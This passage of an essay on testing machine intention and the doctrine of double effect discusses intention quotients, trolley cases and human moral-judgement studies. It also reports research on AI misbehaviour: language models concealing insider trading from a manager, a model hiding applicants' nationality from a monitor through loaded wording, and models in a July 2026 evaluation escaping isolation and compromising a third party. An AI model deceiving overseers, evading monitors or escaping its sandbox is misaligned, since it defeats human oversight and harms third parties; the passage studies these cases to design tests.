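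A false statement can therefore reflect a changed belief, role-play or an attempt to mislead. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a secret service agent who has a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the president that all was well, but its reply included stage directions about its own posture, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

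They explain the difficulty with a triangle of beliefs, desires and actions. If we know two of them, we can often work out the third. We can usually guess what an animal wants, so we can infer something about its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, we may be unsure about both its beliefs and its goals, and many combinations fit the same behaviour. For example, either a changed belief or a changed goal could explain GPT-4's refusal.

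Smith and colleagues think agents that take actions may be easier to interpret than models that only produce text, because an agent's actions can contradict its statements. But they add that real cases also have more possible explanations, which may make those cases even harder to label.

### The intention quotient

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, take a different approach, which does not require the system to respond to a changed environment. They compare what it does with everything else it could have done. They represent the environment as a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. A program then computes three probabilities of reaching some outcome: the lowest that any reasonable policy could achieve (P_min), the highest (P_max), and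 the probability under the agent's own policy (P_agent). The intention quotient is

(P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The quotient is 0 for an agent that does all it can to avoid the outcome and 1 for an agent that does all it can to reach it. The denominator is the scope of agency, which measures how much the agent could change the probability of the outcome. If a car could keep the probability of a collision as low as 0.1 or raise it to 0.9, and its policy results in a probability of 0.7, the quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75 and the scope of agency is 0.8. For a sequence of states, Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the quotients, giving more weight to states where the agent had more influence.

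In one case study, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a crossing. The road is slippery and a parked truck blocks the view. The intention quotient is 0.73, but the scope of agency is only 0.18, because by then the car could do little to change the outcome. Any conclusion requires a scope of at least 0.5, so the program varies the road surface, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution, and repeats the calculation. A quotient of at least 0.75 counts as evidence of intention, and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it.

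Filip Cano Córdoba's thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, explains how the three cars in the study were designed.

| Car's design | Scenarios analysed | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Reckless, ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Undecided |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

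The results match the agents' designs, but the agents were handmade and the simulated street was small. Analysing a neural network would first require translating the relevant part of its behaviour into a policy in the model. According to the thesis, a proper validation would also compare the quotient with people's judgements of the same agents.

For double effect, the quotient has a more basic limitation, because it measures how strongly behaviour favours an outcome but not why. In the ordinary trolley case, the bystander can make the man's death certain or avoid it entirely, and pulls the lever. The quotient for the man's death is therefore 1, the same as for someone who pushes him off the footbridge. Removing the five people from the main track does not distinguish the cases either, because neither agent would then act and both quotients would fall to 0. We can distinguish them only by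 asking what the agent would do if the man's death were certain anyway, or what would happen to the five if he escaped.

The quotient can also count a malfunction as an intention. In an example from the thesis, a self-driving car misreads 30 on speed signs as 80, so it accelerates in slow areas while trying to obey the limit. Its quotient for speeding there would be high. The thesis argues that, for other road users, the fault is equivalent to deliberate speeding. That is a good reason to take the car off the road, but it doesn't make the speeding intentional. Changing the number on the sign would show what the car was responding to.

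### Can an agent intend without a model of the world?

Some trained agents may have no beliefs about consequences. A model-free reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards in which situations. After training, it looks up an action for its current situation without predicting the result. Bratman connects intention with planning, as do Cohen and Levesque, and such an agent does not seem to plan. Cano Córdoba and colleagues accept the connection but hold that learned agents plan implicitly.

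Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin deny that intention requires planning. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, they compare model-free agents to people acting on intuition or habit, whose actions philosophers often regard as intentional. They also apply the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, on which someone intends a result if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The agent's reward function serves as something like a desire. Training made the action more likely because it tended to produce the rewarded result, and this serves as something like a belief that guides action.

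Ashton and Franklin admit that this may stretch "belief" too far. They suggest also using Duff's test of failure, under which an agent intends an effect if it would consider the action a failure without it. Many trained agents estimate how much future reward to expect from each situation, so a sharp fall in the estimate could serve as a sign of disappointment. They conclude that we can perhaps call a model-free agent intentional only together with the environment that trained it. Explaining what it intended then requires access to that environment, because the agent cannot explain its choices.

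CoinRun rewards players for getting the coin, and that reward taught the first agent to run to the right. If we look at the agent's training, as Ashton and Franklin recommend, it seems to have intended to get the coin, but if we look at how it responds when the coin moves, as Ward and colleagues do, it did not.

Smith and colleagues discuss a case with more serious consequences, in which researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided whether to approve them. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The first model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically. It may have been hiding information on purpose, but Smith and colleagues would expect this behaviour to be a simple reflex.

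The guarantee test suggests an experiment in which we tell the second copy each applicant's nationality directly. A model that used critical language in order to pass on this information would no longer need to, whereas a model that used it by reflex would continue. But even if the critical language continued, training would still have selected it for its effect on the decision.

The main dispute is over whether that is enough for intention. Evolution selected the stick insect's shape because it fools predators, and nobody thinks the insect intends to fool them. I think a trained agent with a fixed reflex likewise doesn't intend the reflex's effect. The developers who chose the rewards may still have intended the result, or been careless about it.

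### Causal tests of deception in 2026

Deception is a useful test case because it is usually defined by intention. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, September 2026) reports experiments on two open-weight language models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Open weights let an experimenter read the probability a model gives to each possible answer before it produces one.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single transcript, such as one of the exchanges with GPT-4, is weak evidence of what a model favours. Shkolnikov asked models yes-or-no questions about an equipment log. In cases where the usual sampling rule could produce the false answer, about a fifth of the sampled answers were false, even though the models mostly favoured the true one.

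Asking a model afterwards what it had in mind is no more reliable. Shkolnikov told the models to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so the model was in the same state each time and could not have chosen differently between runs. Yet when asked later what it had chosen, it gave answers spread across the ten options. When the prompt had stated a secret choice, the models assigned that choice a probability of about 99.9 per cent.

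The main experiments used a scenario from earlier work in which Alpha, an automated trader, receives a confidential tip about a merger and trades on it. A manager, Amy, then asks whether Alpha had inside information. In one version, Amy knows only what Alpha reports. In the other, she has already seen the tip, so Alpha cannot hide it from her by denying it. Like guaranteeing the outcome, this removes the effect of Alpha's answer on what Amy knows.

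When Amy had not seen the tip, Gemma's preference for concealment rose by 33 percentage points and Qwen's by 13. The chance of misleading Amy therefore affected the models' answers, but the size of the effect depended heavily on how she worded the question. The increases were 59 and 25 points for positively framed questions, but only 8 points and 1 point for negatively framed ones.

Shkolnikov also gave Alpha the objective of maximizing returns, and varied whether concealment would protect the profits or lose them. A model pursuing that objective should conceal more in the first case and less in the second. Instead, the objective increased concealment in both:

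| Effect of the profit objective on concealment | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When concealment protects the profits | +12 points | +9 points |
| When concealment loses the profits | +3 points | +4 points |

One explanation is that the words made the models imitate a ruthless trader, whether or not ruthlessness was profitable. But Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory, because the models often failed comprehension questions about the payoffs. A model that misunderstood the payoffs might have been trying to make a profit but doing it badly.

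In another exploratory experiment, the prompt said that Alpha's profits were fictional and that the model would receive a separate score for its own performance. Both the profits and the score affected the model's answers, and the score had the larger effect. Finally, telling the models exactly how to mislead Amy, rather than giving them only an objective and a reason to conceal, increased concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen.

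Roles, objectives and the listener's knowledge therefore had causal effects. But none of the experiments showed that a deceptive objective belonged to the model itself, because the prompt or the training data could have supplied it. Shkolnikov knows of no experiment that rules this out.

A moral check may not need to rule out the possibility that a system's objective came from outside it. A hired assassin gets the objective from a client and still intends the victim's death. Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit likewise allows the objective to come from outside. The source of an objective matters for deciding whom to blame and how to prevent a repetition, but a harm can be a means to an objective whatever its source.

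### An intrusion during an evaluation

An incident in July 2026 shows what it would take to apply these tests outside the laboratory. AI models were taking ExploitGym, which evaluates whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. Shkolnikov reports that they escaped their intended isolation and compromised a third party's infrastructure, an event Shkolnikov calls the Hugging Face incident, after the name of the company that hosts many open AI models. The prompt had given the models the task, and the surrounding software kept calling on them to continue until it reached a stopping condition.

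Shkolnikov regards this as strong evidence of dangerous capabilities, but not of malice. That leaves open whether the intrusion was a means to completing the task. The models might have broken in to get something they needed, or an attack they were testing might have spread further than the task required.

An experiment could test whether the models wanted access to the third party's systems or broke in as a by-product, by having those systems already open, say because another intruder had got there first. Models that wanted access would skip the break-in and use the existing opening. If the intrusion was a by-product, they would run the same attack as before, since the opening would make no difference to their plan. A second experiment could put whatever the models took from those systems inside the test environment from the start. If they then stayed inside the environment, the intrusion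 had been a means of getting what they took.

A log of the incident records what the models did when the systems were closed, but it contains neither experiment. Both explanations may fit that log, just as both trolley models fit the same list of deaths. A model's notes about its plan would be useful evidence, but Smith and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its decision.

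Investigators could try to rerun the incident from just before the break-in. They would need the same models and surrounding software, the messages the models had stored for one another, and a safe copy of the systems the models attacked. They would have to repeat the run many times because the models' word choice is partly random. The models might recognize the copy as a test and behave differently. If the investigators told the models that access was already available, the models might refuse to go on, as GPT-4 did with the translation, for reasons unrelated to why they broke in.

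## Testing the principle itself: philosophical objections and human judgement

A program can check a formula correctly and still give an absurd answer. Dennis's *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* describes a smart home that follows the principle of double effect and would not evacuate people from a fire. In its model, being safe is worth +10 and leaving the house is worth −1. People become safe by leaving, so leaving is a bad means to a good end, and HERA's means condition forbids the evacuation. At night, people cannot leave unless they can see. Turning on the lights is worth −1 and being able to see is worth 0, so a program that judges one action at a time also forbids turning on the lights.

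Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification is the right one. Model checking is a form of verification. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) propose building checkable moral rules into the development of AI systems, but stress that any proof holds only relative to the chosen rules and the model of the world. Validating double effect would require finding out whether it is true, or at least whether it fits what people believe about right and wrong. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether it is true, and psychologists have tested whether it fits people's beliefs.

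### Must the bomber look inward?

Two pilots in a just war drop the same bombs on the same military facility, which is next to a children's hospital. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber wants to kill the children so that the enemy will surrender, and bombs the facility only because doing so causes an explosion large enough to kill them. Double effect permits the tactical raid if the military gain is great enough, but it forbids the terror raid.

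Thomson thought this would require an absurd answer to a pilot who asks whether the raid is permissible. We would have to say that it depends on what the pilot would be intending, and the pilot would have to look inward to find out. "What a queer performance this would be!" she wrote (quoted in McMahan, 2009, *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*). For Thomson, the reasons for and against the raid are facts about the world, which are the same for both pilots.

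In *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon distinguishes between using a moral principle to guide action beforehand and using it to appraise how someone decided afterwards. The terror bomber decided badly, and people can easily mistake that criticism of the pilot for a judgement about whether the raid was permissible. Lillehammer (2010) explains in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* that Scanlon's book *Moral Dimensions* treats blame, permissibility and the relevance of intention separately. An intention can change what an act means, by showing the agent's attitude to the victims, without changing whether the act is permissible.

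Scanlon still condemns terror bombing where there is no facility to hit. On his account, deadly force in war is permissible only when it can be expected to bring a military advantage, such as destroying weapons, and frightening civilians is not such an advantage. A program could apply this rule using a list of the benefits that can justify a harm, without any information about the pilot's mind.

By 2009, McMahan thought that such objections had probably made double effect a minority view among moral philosophers. He defends the relevance of intention and replies that nobody has to introspect to decide what is permissible. A conscientious pilot usually has no settled intention until he has decided whether bombing is permissible. A terror bomber who already has a plan may want to know whether it is permissible to bomb *for that reason*, and McMahan says it is not.

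HERA can represent this reply. The modeller gives the pilot two actions with the same equations but different intentions, and the formula permits one and forbids the other. This works only if the means condition covers just the goods the agent intends, because the children's deaths may frighten the enemy into surrender in both cases.

The philosopher Richard Holton finds the idea of looking outward initially compelling, but he approaches double effect through moral resolutions, which people form to resist slipping into wrongdoing. Resolutions suggest a use for looking inward, since a doctor who has resolved to give morphine only for pain may need to check before each new dose that pain is still the reason.

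### The wrong reason for the right act

In another of Thomson's cases, Alfred wants his dying wife to die sooner and buys what he thinks is poison, but is in fact the only cure for her illness. Thomson says he may surely give it to her. The intention condition forbids this because he intends her death, yet if he obeyed the condition, she would die.

McMahan answers that Alfred may give his wife the substance, but not with the intention of killing her. This answer is hard to apply, because while Alfred believes the substance is poison, he has no acceptable reason to give it. McMahan therefore distinguishes what is permissible given the agent's beliefs, given the available evidence, and given the facts. A well-meaning husband with the same false belief would raise the same difficulty, so the case does not test intention alone. A program could report all three verdicts by running the check on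 three models, one for each.

Scanlon's example does not depend on a false belief. A politician rescues a man she hates, only because his death would enrich his heir, her political opponent. Forbidding the rescue would be absurd, and McMahan points out that double effect does not forbid it, because the doctrine rules out bad intentions but does not require admirable ones. In HERA's terms, she intends the man's survival as a means of limiting her opponent's funds. His survival has a positive value, so she also satisfies the good-aim condition.

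Scanlon also argues that permissibility applies only to what an agent can choose, and that people cannot choose what to see as a reason. McMahan imagines someone who could easily save a stranger but is completely indifferent to the stranger's life and would gain nothing by helping. The only reason to help is one this person cannot see. If Scanlon were right, letting the stranger die would not be wrong, and McMahan takes this to refute the argument.

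*Double-effect Reasoning Defended* responds to a related charge, that the doctrine forbids a badly motivated agent from doing something obligatory. Scanlon would instead call the act permissible and blame the agent. Separating permissibility from blame in this way is attractive for a program that advises people. Alfred's wife would die if the program told him the act was forbidden, but not if it told him that the act was permitted and that he was trying to murder her.

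The verdict can also depend on whose action is being judged. McMahan describes a commander who must send either an incompetent pilot with good intentions or a skilled one whose only aim in bombing would be to kill the children. He thinks the skilled pilot would act wrongly, but the commander may send that pilot, because a commander is not responsible for a subordinate's intentions. A formula applied to the commander's order would therefore have to leave out the pilot's aims.

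### Acting because of a harm

Frances Kamm also argues that the victims cannot object to the pilot's intention. In her view, they would die in either raid, and they have no right to be spared merely because the pilot's intention is wrong.

McMahan replies that the same argument would undermine the distinction between killing and letting die, which Kamm accepts. Suppose a murderer is about to kill someone, and a bystander could prevent it only by suffering several broken bones. The bystander may refuse. But it seems wrong for the bystander to shoot the victim first to make sure the organs are fit for transplant, even though the victim would have died at the same time anyway. What the agent does can therefore matter even when it leaves the victim no worse off, and McMahan sees no reason why intention could not matter in the same way.

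Kamm still gives intention a role. Her doctrine of triple effect distinguishes acting *in order to* bring something about from acting *because* it will happen. Suppose someone wants to give a party but would not do so if they had to clean up alone. They give it because they expect the guests to feel indebted and help, but not in order to make them feel indebted. Similarly, the bystander in the loop case turns the trolley to remove the threat on the main line. This creates a new threat, because the trolley would come round from the other side, and the bystander goes ahead only because the man's body will stop it. On Kamm's view, the bystander need not intend to hit him.

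The counterfactual definitions of intention do not draw this distinction, and they count the hit as intended. A programmer would need another test, such as whether the agent would take further steps to ensure that the harm occurs.

McMahan's version of the loop case would be a natural test case. After pulling the lever, the bystander discovers a way to free the man before the trolley arrives. Leaving him there would suggest that the bystander is using him, but it might only show reluctance to let the five die. McMahan thinks that the bystander must free the man, and concludes that sending the trolley towards him was wrong.

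### Which clause would change?

The natural-law tradition, from which double effect comes, gives a different defence of the intention condition. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, offers three reasons why the strictest prohibitions should cover only what people intend. First, choosing something as an end or a means shapes a person's character in a way that accepting a side effect does not. Second, people control what they choose, but the effects also depend on other causes and other people. Third, every choice neglects or damages some good, so nobody could obey an absolute ban on foreseen damage.

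The argument from character is hard to apply to a care robot, which may have no character to shape, but the argument about unavoidable damage applies to any agent.

Moschella also rejects the usual reading of proportion as a sum. That five people outweigh one seems less obvious if the one is the bystander's eight-year-old daughter, or if the five are escaped murderers. She holds that the basic human goods, such as life, knowledge and friendship, have no common measure. Her view would rule out HERA's proportion condition, which adds numbers.

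| View | Change to HERA's formula for double effect |
|---|---|
| Thomson and Scanlon | Delete the conditions that mention intention. Delete or weaken the means condition too, since both permit pulling the lever in the loop |
| McMahan | Keep the intention condition, and state whether the model describes the agent's beliefs, the evidence or the facts |
| Kamm | Forbid harms that the agent acts in order to bring about, but not every harm on which the plan relies |
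| Quinn, on closeness | Replace intended harm with intended involvement that harms the person involved |
| Moschella | Keep the intention and means conditions, and replace the sum in the proportion condition |

The footbridge push kills one person and saves five, so anyone who drops both the intention condition and the means condition needs another way to forbid it, such as giving the push itself a negative value.

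### Do moral reasons keep their force?

A more radical objection is that no finite formula could be right. Moral particularists, most famously Jonathan Dancy, hold that the same fact can favour an action in one case and not in another. Borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if they stole it from a library. HERA gives each fact a fixed value, which particularists reject.

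Dennis and colleagues let values vary with circumstances through logical conditions they call guards. In their smart home, leaving the house normally has a small negative value, but in a fire the value becomes 0, so leaving is no longer the bad means that stopped the other home from evacuating anyone. They used a model checker to prove that whenever the system believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate the house. The proof covers every combination and sequence of the contexts in the model, for one agent that uses the utilitarian principle and another that uses the Kantian one.

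Guards can conflict. If one guard makes screen time good for children in the evening and another makes it bad on school days, the program needs a value for a school-day evening. Dennis and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring any two guards that can hold at the same time to assign the same value to the same fact, and they leave real conflicts for future work. A particularist would add that the guards themselves have exceptions, for example when there is a fire in the fireplace.

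Drechsler and Plump rank independent rules by priority instead of writing exceptions. Protection of life has priority 100, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. The program compares two actions at the highest priority where they break different numbers of rules. If an attacker asks where someone is hiding, telling the truth breaks the rule about life and lying breaks the rule about truthfulness, so the program ranks the lie above the truth. It still records the lie as a violation, which a written exception would hide.

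The ranking handles reasons that are outweighed by stronger ones, but not reasons that no longer apply. A bluff in poker would count as a breach of truthfulness, although most people see nothing wrong with it. A guard would handle that case better. The ranking also counts broken rules rather than victims. In the ordinary trolley case, if pulling the lever and refraining both count as endangering life, each breaks the rule once. Unless a lower-ranked rule separates them, the program reports that it cannot decide, whether there are five people on the main track or five hundred.

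Neither method refutes particularism, since there can always be a new case that the guards and rankings get wrong. But a smart home handles a narrow range of cases, so a finite list may be enough. The objection is more serious for a general-purpose assistant.

Drechsler and Plump treat the rules and their ranking as a declared specification that others can inspect, dispute and change, and they do not claim to have found the correct ethics. Two institutions could therefore run the same program with different priorities. This makes disagreement visible but does not settle who decides. Dennis and colleagues ask whose values such a system encodes, who was left out of the consultation, and when society's values should override a user's. They also warn that the same techniques could encode unethical behaviour just as easily.

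### Changing only the intention

Some critics of double effect say its appeal comes from badly matched examples. Moschella reports that the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff sees no difference in permissibility between cases that differ only in the agent's intention. In *Presumed Innocent?* (2018), Levine, Mikhail and Leslie ran an experiment comparing such cases.

They gave adults the ordinary trolley story in three versions that differed only in the agent's stated intention. In one, he threw the switch to save the five, in another he did it to kill the one, and the third did not mention his intention. A second experiment reversed the numbers, so that the switch saved one person and killed five. For preschool children, they used a story in which a girl puts up a gate that stops a squirrel from eating five children's cookies but sends it to eat another child's. The table gives the share who judged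 the act permissible or, for the children, said that the girl should have done it.

| Stated intention | Save five, kill one (169 adults) | Save one, kill five (165 adults) | Save five cookies, lose one (133 children) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The good effect | 77.8% | 35.3% | 72% |
| None stated | 71.7% | 29.8% | 60% |
| The bad effect | 49.1% | 17.5% | 22% |

Intention clearly affected people's judgements in the ordinary trolley case and in the children's story. In the reversed case the difference was smaller and could be due to chance. The number of lives mattered too, since most people did not accept five deaths to save one person even when the intention was good.

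When the story did not state the agent's intention, 98 per cent of adults assumed that he wanted to save the five, and when he saved one and killed five, 95 per cent assumed that he wanted to save the one. HERA modellers make the same charitable assumption when they list the bystander's intentions. This is probably reasonable for strangers at a railway switch, but it would be a poor default for auditing a system suspected of causing harm.

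HERA's formula for double effect agrees with the majority in all six groups of adults. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the utilitarian formula agrees with the majority in five of them and the sixth was almost evenly split. In that group, where the agent wanted to kill the one person, 27 participants permitted the act and 28 did not. If one of the 28 had permitted it, the utilitarian formula would have matched the majority in all six groups and the double effect formula in five.

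Results also depend on which moral question people are asked. In *Crime and Punishment* (2008), the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that judgements of wrongness and permissibility depend mainly on what the agent believed and wanted, while judgements of blame and punishment also depend on whether the agent caused harm. People judge that someone who tries to burn a classmate and fails has acted about as wrongly as someone who succeeds, but they punish the one who succeeds more. A study of punishment is therefore a poor test of a formula for permissibility.

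The same caution applies to the 2017 study by Kuhnert and colleagues, which was about how difficult people find dilemmas. People may find the trolley case agonizing and still be sure that pulling the lever is permissible.

### Weighing intention against lives

Double effect is a list of conditions that an act must satisfy together. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues instead modelled permissibility as a weighted average. The first part falls as it becomes more likely that the agent intended harm, and the second rises with the number of lives saved minus the number lost:

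permissibility = 0.8 × (score for intention) + 0.2 × (score for lives)

The model infers an agent's intention from the act, using assumptions about how common murderous agents are and how much more people value a brother than a stranger. For instance, if an agent diverts a trolley from one stranger to five, the model infers that the agent is more likely to have wanted to kill.

One hundred people recruited online judged 11 versions of the ordinary trolley case as a test of the model. Each track had one, two or five strangers on it, or the agent's brother. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97, and a version with fewer adjustable parameters reached 0.95. People found it less permissible to kill the brother than a stranger to save the same number of people, and less permissible to save the brother as the number of strangers killed increased.

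The fit is impressive, but the modellers could adjust several parameters to match the answers. The two scores also overlap, because the model uses the number of lives to infer the intention. In all 11 versions, the death on the side track was a side effect, so the correlation is no evidence that the model treats harmful means correctly. For the loop case, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared their model only with the general pattern in earlier research.

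Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, directly tested whether using harm as a means affects moral judgement, with stories that do not involve railways. Their causal graphs varied whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent caused it or failed to prevent it. GPT-4 then turned the graphs into stories. In one, an architect can renovate a park, but the neighbours would temporarily lose the use of it.

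After 80 people had rated how good and bad the outcomes were, another 100 judged ten of the milder scenarios, each in eight versions that varied whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it was avoidable, and whether it involved an act or an omission. They rated harm as less permissible when it was a means than when it was a side effect, but the difference was only 0.09 on the rating scale. Whether the harm was avoidable made a larger difference, of 0.24. There was no clear sign that people judged acts more harshly than omissions, and the estimated difference was slightly in the opposite direction. However, an omission in these scenarios meant failing to stop another person, which differs from letting a trolley roll on.

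Avoidability matters in the overloaded boat case because the biggest person would have drowned anyway. People seem to judge such harms more leniently, which is consistent with a but-for test of causation, under which the crew did not cause the death. They might instead accept that the crew caused the death but find it easier to justify.

### When badness makes an effect intentional

In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a new programme to make money and says he doesn't care at all about its effect on the environment. In one version, the programme harms the environment, and 82 per cent said the chairman harmed it intentionally. In the other, it helps the environment, and only 23 per cent said he helped it intentionally.

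Under the counterfactual definitions, the chairman intends neither the harm nor the help, because he would still have the same reason to approve the programme if the environmental effect were certain anyway. If most people are right, these definitions leave out part of what makes an effect intentional.

This would also make double effect circular. The program must determine what the agent intends before it can evaluate the act, but people seem to judge an effect's badness before they decide whether it was intentional. Counting every bad effect that an agent knowingly causes as intentional would, like oblique intent, forbid pulling the lever in the ordinary trolley case.

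A defender of a value-free definition can reply that doing something intentionally differs from acting in order to bring it about. The chairman may harm the environment intentionally without approving the programme in order to harm it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked whether the agent threw the switch "in order to" kill, and in every version people were more likely to say that he acted in order to save than in order to kill. A value-free definition can therefore be compatible with Knobe's finding if it defines the agent's purpose, but it should not be presented as covering everything that people mean by "intentional".

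### How people assign causes when an AI is involved

Ordinary judgements of causation are not neutral either. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told 50 people about a user who asks an AI system to make money. The system does so by hacking into bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42.

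In a second study, with over 50 people in each group, some participants read that the user had told the AI to hack the accounts. The ratings reversed, to 62 for the AI and 82 for the user. Yet these participants thought the loss would have been about as unlikely without the AI as without the user. A but-for test would therefore treat the two as about equal causes, so people were responding to something else, perhaps to who was in control.

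When an AI instead told a person to hack the accounts, participants rated the person as the greater cause. Adding a developer who had neglected or ignored safety tests lowered the ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI.

In the last study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, this reduced the user's causal rating from 51 to 25, although the user did the same thing in both versions. Splitting one variable into two can change the result of a formula, and it appears that describing one thing as two can change people's judgements in much the same way. Surveying the public will not settle how finely to divide a model if people's answers depend on the division.

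### Language models as moral judges

Fränken and colleagues gave their ten scenarios to two language models, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Like people, both judged harm less permissible when it was a means to an end or was avoidable. They were less reliable about intention, often refusing to answer or choosing the lowest rating. When GPT-4 was asked to write two versions of a story in the same reply, one with the harm as a means and one with it as a side effect, it often confused the two, so the researchers had to request them separately.

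Newer models give more decisive answers, but matching people's judgements on fixed cases may not mean much. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. They changed the context by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with family. Most changes made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

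A survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios found shifts of similar size, but people responded most to family ties (12 points) and least to explicit benefits (8 points), whereas most of the models responded most to explicit benefits. One model, OpenHermes, agreed with the majority view in only 35 per cent of the original scenarios, yet its shifts were closer to people's than those of some models that agreed much more often. A language model can therefore give the usual verdict on the trolley case but differ from people when a detail changes.

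Sauter and Schirmer were also able to raise or lower a model's sensitivity to context by altering its internal activations. They suggest that a legal system might need less sensitivity and a personal assistant more. Dennis and colleagues' question about who chooses the values applies here too, although the choice is now a level of sensitivity rather than a list of rules.

### What can agreement show?

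Agreement with people's judgements is direct evidence that a formula works if it is meant to predict what they will accept, but only indirect evidence if it is meant to identify what is permissible, because most people could be wrong.

Philosophers on both sides of the debate over double effect rely on intuitions about cases. Thomson finds it permissible to divert the trolley in the loop case, and uses that judgement as an argument against double effect. McMahan finds diverting the trolley in that case almost indistinguishable from pushing the man off the footbridge. He adds that if critics of double effect may appeal to intuitions about trolleys, they must also respect the far more widely shared conviction that terrorism is generally wrong while some wars are justified. A survey could measure how many people share each intuition, but it could not establish which intuition is correct.

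The experiment by Levine and colleagues shows that many people's answers about permissibility change with the agent's intention. This does not refute Scanlon either, since he would expect the same result if people confuse judging the act with judging the agent. A better test would ask participants for advice before anyone acts. They could learn that a man is about to throw the switch because he hates the person on the side track, and that they can stop him by locking it. Someone who calls his act impermissible but would leave the switch unlocked may be condemning only the man. Even this response would not be conclusive, because McMahan would also let him save the five.

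Human judgement is more useful for catching mistakes than for choosing between well-developed theories. Besides checking that the program follows its theory, Dennis recommends sanity checks for overriding safety concerns and legal limits, and tests on scenarios where the correct choice is known. Few people of any moral outlook would keep a family in a burning house to avoid the inconvenience of going outside, so a formula that produces this result needs repair, however the loop case is resolved.
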